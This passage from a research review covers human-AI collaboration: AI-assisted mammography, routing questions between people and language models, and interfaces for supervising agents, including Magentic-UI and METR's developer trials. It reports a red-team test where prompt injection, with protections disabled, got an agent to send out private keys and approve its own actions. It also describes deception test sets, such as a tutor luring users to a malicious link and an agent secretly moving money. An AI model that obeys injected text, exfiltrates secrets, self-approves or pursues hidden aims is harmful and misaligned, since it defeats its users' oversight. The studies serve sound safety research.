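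The result fits Bainbridge's argument that people lose skills they stop using, but it is weak evidence. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then compare how both groups perform without AI on similar patients. MASAI's procedure may offer some protection against this loss, because radiologists read each mammogram before turning on the AI's marks, but the trial did not test their unaided skill afterwards.

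### What sorting avoids, and what the doctor still has to do

Sorting saves work even if the doctor doesn't know exactly how far to trust the AI. If the AI gives a cancer too low a score, one radiologist still reads the mammogram, but a second does not. In Agarwal's experiment, the benefit in every case depended on the radiologist correctly combining two overlapping estimates, which most people find hard.

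The advice in MASAI was also easier to use, because a mark points to a place on the image that the radiologist can examine again, as it does in colonoscopy, while a probability gives her nothing to inspect. The radiologists had up to 20 months to get used to the system, and tests on the women they recalled showed them which suspicions were right. Such feedback was associated with better results in the experiments that Berger and colleagues reviewed. This does not prove which of these features mattered, because the two studies also differed in the disease, the AI system and the standard of accuracy.

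Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue that AI and radiologists should have separate roles. They reject both complete automation and full reliance on assistance. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar describes current practice as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

If AI alone had read the lower-risk mammograms in MASAI, screening would have missed roughly 34 to 44 cancers. This estimate assumes that 87 to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, as in earlier studies of the same AI version. Single readers would then have found the rest among the nearly 49,000 mammograms with lower scores, reading about 1,100 to 1,400 mammograms for each cancer. A health service could reasonably ask whether that time would save more lives elsewhere, or whether the AI could safely clear at least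 the mammograms with the lowest scores.

Current rules mostly still require a doctor. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists made every recall decision. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that Germany's programme goes further and requires two independent radiologists, so a clinic there could not adopt the Swedish procedure unchanged and get the same savings. Agarwal and colleagues note that AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually support clinical decisions rather than make them. Sánchez describes one exception, an autonomous system for diabetic eye disease that met the FDA's targets in a trial of 900 people, with no specialist checking its results at the clinic.

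Accountability is one reason to keep a doctor involved in diagnosis. A patient diagnosed without AI knows that the doctor is accountable, but Sánchez argues that when an algorithm contributes, accountability is spread among the developer, the hospital and the person using it. A doctor's signature gives the patient someone to hold to account but does not ensure the doctor can catch the AI's mistakes.

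Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. The survey concluded that people largely cannot provide the oversight these policies require. A radiologist who sees more than a thousand mammograms for each cancer does the kind of monitoring in which attention tends to lapse. Margondai and colleagues suggest adding known errors to the work and measuring how many reviewers catch.

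## A 2026 test of dividing questions between people and a language model

In the Swedish breast screening trial, an AI's risk score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. A similar score can determine whether a person answers a question at all. Routing means using a rule to send each case to either a person or the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether routing produces synergy when the language model is much more accurate than the people it works with.

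Machine-learning researchers call this problem learning to defer. In the simplest version, the AI answers when its confidence is high and otherwise defers to a person. More elaborate versions learn when to defer from records of which cases the person and the AI each got right. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), most results come from narrow prediction tasks and weak models. The standard methods also assume that a person's accuracy is fixed, although help and practice can change it.

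### The questions and the people

Xu and colleagues took 1,886 questions from nine sources. They looked for questions on which AI clearly beats ordinary people, so the gap between the two is partly due to the selection. The model got 98.3% right on one set of 300 factual questions, which left people almost nothing to correct, and the researchers dropped that set from the routing test. In three other sets, participants read a transcript and judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get its user to click a malicious link.

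The model was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that stronger ones have since surpassed. The unaided answers came from 420 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person answered about 18 questions in just under an hour and was paid £15 an hour. They could search the web and use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely only on AI, so their scores may include some AI help.

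### How the routing worked

GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers used its most common answer as the AI's answer, and the average confidence of the replies that gave that answer as the AI's confidence. They combined three people's answers to each question in the same way.

The researchers then calibrated the stated confidence, replacing it with the share of answers at that confidence that were right. If answers given with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time, their calibrated confidence is 70%. The researchers worked out this conversion on 40% of the questions. On the same questions, they tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and chose the ones that gave the most right answers for each type of task. They kept these thresholds fixed when scoring the remaining 952 questions.

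The simplest rule sent a question to people whenever the AI's confidence fell below the threshold, and it got 69.2% right. A second rule sent people the same questions but discarded their answers when they were unsure, and it got 69.3% right, as the table below shows.

| Task (source) | People | AI | With routing | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up (FACTS Search) | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
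| Questions on long texts (QuALITY) | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 89.4% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 68.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% | 78.4% |
| Expert academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% | 25.0% |
| Tutor with a secret aim (Hidden Agenda) | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Assistant defending false answers (Web of Lies) | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
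| Agent with a secret second task (SHADE-Arena) | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 79.7% |
| All 952 questions | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 77.8% |

### Four more right answers in 952

The overall gain from 68.9% to 69.3% amounts to four questions. People and AI were both right on 390 questions and both wrong on 211. Only the AI was right on 266, and only the people were right on 85, or 8.9% of all questions. A perfect router, which always picked the right partner when there was one, would get 741 questions right (390 + 266 + 85). The real router sent people only nine of the 85 questions on which they could have corrected the AI. Since the total rose by four, it must also have replaced about five right AI answers with wrong ones. A fair coin tossed 14 times would split at least as unevenly as nine to five about 40% of the time, so the gain could easily be luck.

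The AI's confidence was a poor way to identify those 85 questions. It averaged 0.77 where only the AI was right, 0.65 where only the people were right and 0.52 where both were wrong. A threshold high enough to catch most of the 85 would also send people many of the questions that only the AI gets right, which are three times as numerous as the 85. A lower threshold avoids that loss but tends to send them questions that nobody gets right. Even the best threshold, chosen by looking at the test answers, reached only 69.5%.

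On the three deception sets, the AI's confidence did not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer was no more likely to have the higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Calibration cannot fix this, because it changes the number attached to each confidence level without separating right answers from wrong ones. These sets made up 19% of the test questions but contained 28 of the 85 (33%) that only people got right.

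Xu and colleagues also read the questions on which people and AI disagreed. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed when the assistant was trying to get a researcher's email address, while the AI detected suspicious links. In FACTS Search, people corrected the AI only on questions that required looking up a single fact. A router could use patterns like these instead of confidence. Shi and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Xu's, later had a language model route questions by their content. This router found more of the people's useful corrections than one that relied on how consistently the AI answered, but it also overruled more of the AI's right answers.

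### Two likely answers, or a question in parts

People might add more if the AI helped them. Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of help on 122 of the questions where GPT-5-mini's confidence was lowest. In one, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, the model split the question into parts and answered each one, and the participant completed the parts where the model's confidence was below 0.8. The model then combined all the parts into a final answer.

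| Result on the 122 questions | Individual answers | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| People unaided | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| People shown two answers | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Question split into parts | 26.3% | 29.5% |
| AI alone | 37.7% | 37.7% |

Seeing two answers raised individuals' accuracy by almost ten points, but most of that gain disappeared under majority voting, which already removes many individual mistakes. With majority voting, people who saw two answers beat the AI by one question out of 122.

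The help worked mainly when the AI was already right, raising individual accuracy on those questions from 43.5% to 60.9%. When the AI was wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants adopted the wrong suggestion in 61% of those cases, which Xu and colleagues interpret as overreliance. The wrong suggestions did little measurable harm, though, because unaided participants already got about four in five of these questions wrong.

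Splitting questions worked best when each part could be looked up separately. On 20 FACTS Search questions, this method got 55% right, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the model alone. On QuALITY, it raised the score from 37.5% to 62.5%. But the model also scored 62.5% alone and left only 0.5% of the parts to people, so this looks more like the model answering by itself than helping a person.

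Splitting produced no right answers to the 17 questions about deception. The model broke the gardening conversation into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and cats, with none about whether the tutor had a hidden aim. It turned the transcript of an agent that secretly moved money into 14 questions about details such as spreadsheet columns, and confidently answered them all itself. People who saw two answers got 13 of the 17 right, while unaided people got 9 and the AI got 14.

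### Why fact-checking went better

An earlier experiment found clearer synergy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people and an AI to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, trained to search the web, select quotations and reach a verdict. Its confidence was the share of repeated attempts that gave the same verdict. The AI got 87.7% right, and a majority vote of people from Prolific got 80.6%.

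Routing sent people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. On these, people got 71.3% right and the AI 60.5%. That difference of about 30 sentences raised the score on the whole set to 89.3%. In Xu's experiment, by contrast, people did slightly worse than the AI even on the questions where it was least confident. This may be partly because a fact-check has only two possible verdicts. An unsure model does little better than chance, so a person with a search engine can beat it. Many of Xu's hard questions need specialist knowledge, and people get those wrong too.

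Jain and colleagues then compared nine kinds of help on the sentences that routing would leave to people. Only one significantly improved overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3% for individuals. It showed the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. With this help, participants did better than unaided people when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong. Participants who also saw the reasoning and verdict got 86% right when the AI was right, but did worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Offering to double their pay for accurate work did not reduce this overreliance.

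Routing reached 91.3% accuracy with a majority vote of people who saw only the evidence. Practice may explain some of the improvement over 89.3%, because many of these participants could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a repeat of the experiment with more practised people, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and the evidence no longer helped. Seeing the verdict, reasoning and confidence together made these more practised participants less accurate.

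Routing still worked in that later round, reaching 90.3%. This offers some reassurance about a weakness in the design, since Jain and colleagues had chosen the threshold on the same sentences they used to score it. The later round used new human answers but the same sentences and AI verdicts, so a test on new sentences is still necessary.

### Newer models make the same errors harder to catch

Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, using 3,957 questions related to AI safety and 416 people from Prolific. The majority vote of unaided people was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. People's errors overlapped less with each model's errors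 than the two models' errors overlapped with each other, so these participants were a better source of corrections than a second AI model.

The routers still could not find the corrections. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data set, partners and ways to measure and calibrate confidence. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better partner alone.

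Help also seemed to do more harm than in Xu's experiment. Shi and colleagues showed participants Sonnet's three likeliest answers in random order, without its confidence, to discourage them from simply accepting its first choice. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy was 36.7% without this help and 20.6% with it. Splitting questions with Gemini produced a similar drop, from 36.2% to 21.8%. Both methods improved accuracy where the model was right, so overall accuracy barely changed despite the loss of useful corrections. But the researchers cannot show that they assigned participants to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

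### What online participants can tell us about experts

Few people on Prolific can correct a model on organic chemistry. Participants in Xu's experiment got 44.3% of the GPQA Diamond questions right, and even that may overstate their ability, because the correct option always came first and they chose the first option unusually often. A chemist would probably correct more of the model's errors. The 8.9% figure is therefore more relevant to tasks that need no degree, such as noticing a manipulative tutor, and does not estimate how much experts could add.

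Jain and colleagues used specially trained fact-checkers, three for each sentence, but only to establish the correct verdicts. The design assumes that trained people are more reliable than either the AI or the online participants. It cannot measure how well the fact-checkers would work with the AI, because their judgments determine which answers count as correct.

Medicine offers better evidence on experts. In Agarwal's calculation for professional radiologists, a form of routing usually performed best. But the AI was a specialised classifier, so the result does not show that a language model can route questions well between itself and experts.

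Stronger models also leave experts less to correct. On the factual questions that Xu's team dropped, even a perfect partner could have added only 1.7 points to GPT-5-mini's score. Shi and colleagues accepted only data sets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected several because AI already scored about 96%. Their 12.7% figure therefore applies only to tasks chosen because AI still does poorly on them.

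## Magentic-UI and the design of interfaces for supervising agents

Routing determines who answers a question before work starts. An agent that books travel or writes a report takes many steps, so its user can also step in along the way to correct the plan, refuse an action or finish the job herself. Whether she does so in time depends largely on what the interface shows her and lets her change.

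### Control or delegation: a debate from 1997

Long before language models, researchers disagreed about how much control users should give up. Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated this before two conference audiences in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, wanted users to keep control. He had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for software in which users select things by pointing, see the effects of their actions almost at once and can reverse them.

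One of Shneiderman's examples was a chart of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. The limit was 25 days, and anyone could see that many cases had taken far longer. The chart also contained odd lines of dots, which his team took for a bug. The lines turned out to be groups of youths whom a county had processed together after drug raids. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that a person can spot in a tenth of a second. He also thought that people could take responsibility for their decisions if they felt in control of the software.

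Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, replied that the World Wide Web was too large and changed too often to lay out on a screen, and that many new computer users could not program a video recorder. People with too much to do already delegate to assistants and students, and she expected them to delegate to software for the same reason. Her agents would learn a user's habits, take the initiative and keep running while the user did something else.

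Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Alan Wexelblat had been photographing the debate with it, and nearly all his pictures were useless because he did not know that it focused on the centre of the frame, where there was a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman thought the blame might be shared among himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for misusing it, and the manufacturer for a design that gave no warning.

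### Act, ask or wait

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed combining automation with direct manipulation. Its prototype, LookOut, helped people schedule meetings. Such a program has to decide whether to act by itself, ask the user or leave her alone.

Lecture slides from UBC, the University of British Columbia, set out the calculation as a comparison of four outcomes: the software acts or does not act, and the user wants the action or does not. Let p be the probability that she wants it, U the cost of an unwanted action and M the cost of failing to take a wanted one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)U, and waiting has an expected cost of pM. Acting is therefore better when:

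p > U / (U + M)

Suppose a program reads an email and could send out a meeting invitation. If it sends one the user did not want, she spends nine minutes withdrawing it and explaining. If it fails to send one she wanted, she spends one minute sending it herself. The program should therefore act only if it is more than 9 / (9 + 1) = 90% sure that she wants the invitation.

Now suppose the program can also ask, and that reading and answering the question takes her half a minute. Waiting is best when p is below 0.5, asking between 0.5 and about 0.94, and acting above that. If a question took her more than 54 seconds, perhaps because it broke her concentration, asking would never be the best choice.

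The rule depends on a reliable p, which language models do not always provide, as Xu's questions about deception showed. The costs are also hard to set in advance, because one user may not mind an action that would embarrass another.

### Booking a shuttle with Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that gives users several ways to supervise an agent. A language model called the orchestrator assigns steps to other agents, which browse the web, write code and handle files, and it can also assign steps to the user. In the paper's main example, an employee wants to book a shuttle to work for the next day.

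The employee types the request, and the orchestrator drafts a plan. She corrects the booking link and specifies her pick-up spot, and the agent does nothing until she accepts the plan. This process is called co-planning. Each step of the plan is a short instruction in ordinary language. A plan written as a computer program could handle more complicated sequences, but fewer people could read it. Mozannar and colleagues expect corrections at this stage to take less effort than corrections after a long run. For instance, a user may know that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger she wants, while the agent plans to look on Amazon.

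The agent then works in a browser that the employee can see. She pauses it, picks a different seat herself and hands the browser back. Engineers in the 1970s called this trading control. The orchestrator can also ask her for help, for example when a website requires proof that the visitor is human, but it is instructed to try the other agents first. The designers worked out the wording of those instructions by using the system, because they had no data on when to interrupt someone. Routing researchers have an easier job, since they can check who answered each question correctly.

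Before making the payment, the agent shows the employee an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse a single action. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, never or possibly irreversible. Uploading a file is labelled always irreversible, so it needs approval, while scrolling is labelled never irreversible and does not. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a separate language model judges whether to request approval. This is a coarse version of Horvitz's rule, because it accounts for how bad a mistake would be but does not calculate how likely the user is to want the action. Commercial agents such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code also have to decide which actions need a prompt.

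While the agent works, the employee starts a second session to summarise new papers in her field, and a marker shows her which session needs attention. When the booking is done, she checks it by reviewing the agent's actions, and she could also ask follow-up questions. She books the shuttle often, so she saves the procedure. A language model turns the record of the run, including her messages, into a plan she can edit and reuse.

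Mozannar and colleagues also attacked the system in 24 scenarios. Some used prompt injection, in which a web page contains instructions meant for the agent. With the default settings, no attack succeeded. When the researchers switched the protections off, injected instructions got the agent to send out private security keys and to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions. An approval prompt therefore protects the user only if the agent cannot answer it itself. Magentic-UI also isolates the agents by running them in sealed software containers, with a fresh browser that holds none of the user's passwords.

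### A test with simulated users

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether this kind of help improves results on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Each question has one correct answer and may require web searches, files or code. Magentic-UI ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and a second language model played the user. The simulated user commented on plans, answered requests for help and gave its own answer if the agent produced none.

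| Condition | Questions answered correctly | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | – |
| With a user played by a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With a user played by GPT-4o, given extra information | 51.9% | 10% |

The extra information was a human-written plan for solving each question. The 10% rate understates the help, because the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks. If all of those answers were right, they would account for 18 of the 21.6 points gained. The plans often contained the solution. The researchers adjusted the simulated user's instructions to stop it giving the solution away, but it still did so in 6% of the tasks that Magentic-UI answered itself.

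Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time, not only when the system asks. But a real user rarely has a worked solution to the task she is delegating. She may also be away from her desk, skim the plan or give bad advice. The simulated user had none of these limitations, so its score could easily be higher than a real person's.

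People score 92% on GAIA without the agent, so Magentic-UI was far less accurate, even with help, than a person working alone. Any benefit would have to come from saving time, which Mozannar and colleagues did not measure. They describe the help as taking a fraction of the effort of manual work, but it came from a simulated user, so no person spent any time on it.

The Magentic-UI researchers also watched 12 real users, each of whom ran three tasks at once. The users found the system fairly easy to operate, but only five wanted to use it often, and their main complaint was that it was slow. Most changed the plan to suit their preferences. They disagreed about approval prompts. Six saw no need for one before the agent put an item in a shopping cart, while two wanted more prompts than were strictly necessary. In Horvitz's terms, they assigned different utilities to an unwanted action, so no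 single threshold for asking approval would have suited them all.

### Sharing a workspace with real users

Cocoa, an earlier system for scientific research, also lets the user edit the agent's plan and assign each step to herself or to the agent. According to Mozannar and colleagues, Cocoa cannot hand a step over unexpectedly or revise the plan once work has begun, as Magentic-UI can. It therefore works best when the user can tell in advance which steps need her.

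In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), the agent and the user share a document or notebook, and either can edit it or send a message at any time. In the experiment, 99 people took part in 150 sessions of travel planning, data analysis or writing a paper's related-work section. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, first decided whether to act, send a message or do nothing. These are Horvitz's three options, but here a language model chose between them without explicitly calculating their drawbacks.

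Users then compared the joint result with one that an autonomous agent had produced from the initial request.

| Task | Joint result preferred | 95% confidence interval | Satisfaction with working together (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plan | 86% | 76 to 96% | 3.78 |
| Data analysis | 74% | 62 to 86% | 4.06 |
| Related work | 66% | 53 to 79% | 3.06 |

The advantage was largest for travel plans, which depend heavily on preferences that a first request leaves out. A longer initial request might have helped an autonomous agent close part of the gap. Users may also favor plans they helped make. Nobody did the tasks without the agent, so the experiment measures how much people improved the agent's work, not augmentation or synergy.

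The agent communicated badly in 65% of the sessions, for example by working without telling the user what it was doing or by summarising its actions poorly. In 40% it lost track of the situation, sometimes repeating a question that the user had already answered. Users were least satisfied with related-work tasks, where they had firm views on how to organise the papers and often had to direct the agent step by step.

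Real users made up for many of these failures, and every session with them produced a finished result. When the same agent planned trips with simulated users, only 73.5% of sessions did. The simulations would therefore have been a poor guide to how many real pairs would finish, but they were more useful for finding the agent's faults, since the types of error ranked similarly by frequency in both settings.

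Shao and colleagues also compared this arrangement with one in which the person and the agent had to take turns, as in an ordinary chat. Professionals recruited through a freelancing site made 20 comparisons for each of two tasks, travel planning and data analysis. In both tasks, 70% of the comparisons favored working without turns. In the main experiment, 21 to 32% of users' actions were their own edits or searches in the workspace and the rest were communication with the agent, so people evidently wanted both Maes's delegation and Shneiderman's direct control.

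### Errors that people miss in the trace

A user can correct an agent only if she notices that something is wrong. Most agents show a trace, which is a record of their steps and reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in these traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

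The first seems to draw on the same sessions as the Magentic-UI user study, since the tasks and many of the quotations match, but it also reports whether the results were correct. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 gave a wrong result. The hardest task was working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts failed. In six of them, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's own website and decided to trust it anyway.

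Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three summaries instead. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions. A cited summary explained the answer in prose, with links to evidence. A specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. People caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. The researchers tested each design on different tasks, so the differences may partly reflect how hard the errors were to spot.

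People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this judgment, because a sensible sequence of steps looks the same whether or not the agent carried out each step properly. The specification leaves out much of the process. People caught the most errors with it, but they took almost nine minutes per task, compared with about six and a half with the other designs.

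For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added a specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it showed the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half wrong, using the ordinary trace for four and the new display for the other four.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
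|---|---|---|---|
| Time on wrong answers that people caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Time on all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (about 0 to 1.88) |

Judging by these percentages and their breakdown, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display because people rejected two right answers when they had only the ordinary trace. They caught errors 41 seconds faster with the new display, but with so few participants, even that difference could be due to chance.

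The rise in confidence may matter more, because someone who is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to check it again. The green ticks are a likely cause. The researchers placed them by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. An interface that checked each requirement independently would be harder to build, but it could warn the user about errors the agent missed.

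In the earlier formula for when delegation saves time, review time (R) was almost four minutes and the share of errors people caught (d) was about 54%. The new display lowered R slightly and did not change d. In everyday use d may be lower, because participants could redo the task in a browser and many did, but several said they would not make that effort outside the study.

Having users help write the plan may not solve the problem either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by He and colleagues, who found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent only when they should.

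### Watching several agents at once

Many of the people who tried Magentic-UI wanted to leave it running and do something else. One said that watching it the whole time would defeat the purpose. But each additional agent produces more work to check. Suppose each agent works for 20 minutes on a task and its user needs four minutes to review the result. She can keep at most six agents busy, because six reviews fill the 24-minute cycle and leave her no time for anything else. The new display cut review time by 12 seconds on average, which would not be enough for her to take on a seventh agent.

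*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows all of a user's agents on one screen, as workers at desks in a cartoon office. The user can open a desk to see a timeline, the agent's files or its commands. She can interrupt an agent, change its task or have a stronger model take over.

Eight people answered questions about what agents had done, using either AgentGUI or the agents' standard dashboard. With AgentGUI they took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. The questions tested whether participants could look up facts, such as how an agent had spent its time, and participants received guidance on where to find the information. Finding an error is harder, because nobody tells the user where to look or whether there is one. Participants also studied one agent's trace at a time, so the experiment did not test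 how well people can supervise several agents at once.

A language model can also save the user's attention by doing some of the supervising. AgentGUI includes an automated manager that breaks a task into criteria, checks the agent's files against them and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. Zhao and colleagues tested it on small models that had to produce 15 files from an invented patient record. The table shows how often the models completed the task. Model size is measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

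| Model size (parameters) | Before the audit | After one audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 10% | 26% |
| 2 billion | 54% | 70% |
| 4 billion | 44% | 78% |
| 9 billion | 92% | 98% |

These gains are not yet evidence that a model can replace a human reviewer. The scoring program checked only whether the files existed, not whether their contents were right. The manager audited only work that this program had found incomplete, and a user with open-ended work has no such program. The manager, at 27 billion parameters, was also much larger than the agents it supervised, so its advice may have helped partly because it was the more capable model.

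Leading models have also had trouble finding errors in traces. Zhao and colleagues point to TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark on which such models located only a small fraction of them. Newer models may well do better, but simpler signals, such as an unusually long run, could also help a user decide what to check first. On one set of website tasks, Magentic-UI's median running time was 114 seconds when it succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed.

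Once a user finds an error, she needs a quick way to fix it. Magentic-UI's users asked to return to the step that went wrong, change it and continue from there. AGDebugger, an earlier tool, similarly lets developers reset the work of a team of agents and edit the messages the agents send one another. Without such features, a user may have to run an hour-long task again because of a mistake at the start.

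### Whether stronger agents need the help

Most of the gains from collaboration in these experiments involved GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. By July 2025 the best autonomous system had scored 80% on GAIA's test questions, while Magentic-UI with its well-informed simulated user had reached 51.9% on a different set of GAIA questions. The scores are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a better agent would have helped more than the simulated user did. Zhao's largest model likewise gained only six points from the audit, and had room to gain at most eight.

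As in chess, human help in fixing errors should matter less as the machines improve. People who took over Magentic-UI's browser often did so because the agent was slow or had made a mistake. But they also took over to make a choice themselves, to look at something that interested them or to avoid giving the agent personal information, and they would still have those reasons if the agent were more accurate.

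Magentic-UI also guessed at facts that only its user knew. It assumed that the family lived in Washington State when it priced tickets for the Seattle Children's Museum, but not when it priced tickets for the Seattle Aquarium. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that each assumption was the easier one to work with, because the museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium shows its resident price only after the visitor ticks a box. A better agent might recognise that it needs to ask, so that the user answers one question instead of reading a long trace. The agent could also save her answer for next time.

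Several people who ordered food with Magentic-UI added dishes after they saw the menu, and others changed the format of a result after seeing it. Questions at the start would not have revealed these wishes. People and AI will probably keep working together longest on tasks like these, where people need to see results before they know what they want, though they may not use approval prompts or sign off on plans.

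A better test would repeat Collaborative Gym's comparison using a current agent. The autonomous version should get the user's preferences in writing before it starts, so that the comparison measures the value of working together rather than that of a fuller brief. Some participants should also do the task alone, and outside judges should rate the results without knowing who produced them.

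## Trials of AI tools with software developers

METR has twice compared working with AI to working without it, a comparison that Collaborative Gym did not make. The participants were software developers working on tasks from their own projects.

Most earlier trials had found that AI helps programmers. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials at three companies with 4,867 developers, and those who had a code-completion tool finished 26% more tasks. But the number of tasks also goes up when people split the same work into smaller pieces. Other researchers timed developers on artificial exercises, such as writing a very basic web server, which probably resemble much of the code language models learn from. METR timed developers on real work, and had them define each task before randomly assigning whether they could use AI for it.

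### Slower with AI, but convinced of the opposite

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Between February and June 2025, they completed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, that took about two hours each. They finished most tasks with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that another developer usually reviews before it is added to the project. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Much stronger models have since replaced these two.

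Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about how AI would affect the times. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI.

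### The explanations METR tested

Becker and colleagues used screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks to examine 20 possible reasons for the slowdown, and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best, as the break-even rule for delegation would suggest. The projects were large, averaging over 1.1 million lines of code, and developers said AI did worse in them. AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Its output was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. Finally, the developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it did not help.

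Six other explanations for the slowdown looked unlikely. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it, so an unfamiliar editor was not the cause. Developers rarely broke the ban on AI, and they used it in most tasks that allowed it. The models were among the best available at the time. Abandoned tasks, the way METR measured time and the way it estimated the effect did not explain the result either.

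The evidence on the remaining nine was unclear:

- Developers may have overused AI because they were in a study, though those who said so slowed down about as much as the rest.
- The tasks were somewhat shorter than usual, and developers chose the order in which to do them.
- AI may have tempted them to do more than the task required, since they wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with it.
- Their first pull requests may have been worse, but reviewers' requests cost them about the same amount of extra time in both conditions.
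- Waiting for the AI took only 4% of their time.
- More practice or better prompting might have helped, but there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.
- Some developers found AI less effortful, so they may have accepted slower work in return for easier work.

The trial had only 246 tasks, so comparisons between subgroups are too imprecise to settle any of this. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time. The trial did not time AI working alone, so it could test for augmentation but not synergy. In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or tests that the project required.

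### A second trial and the tasks it missed

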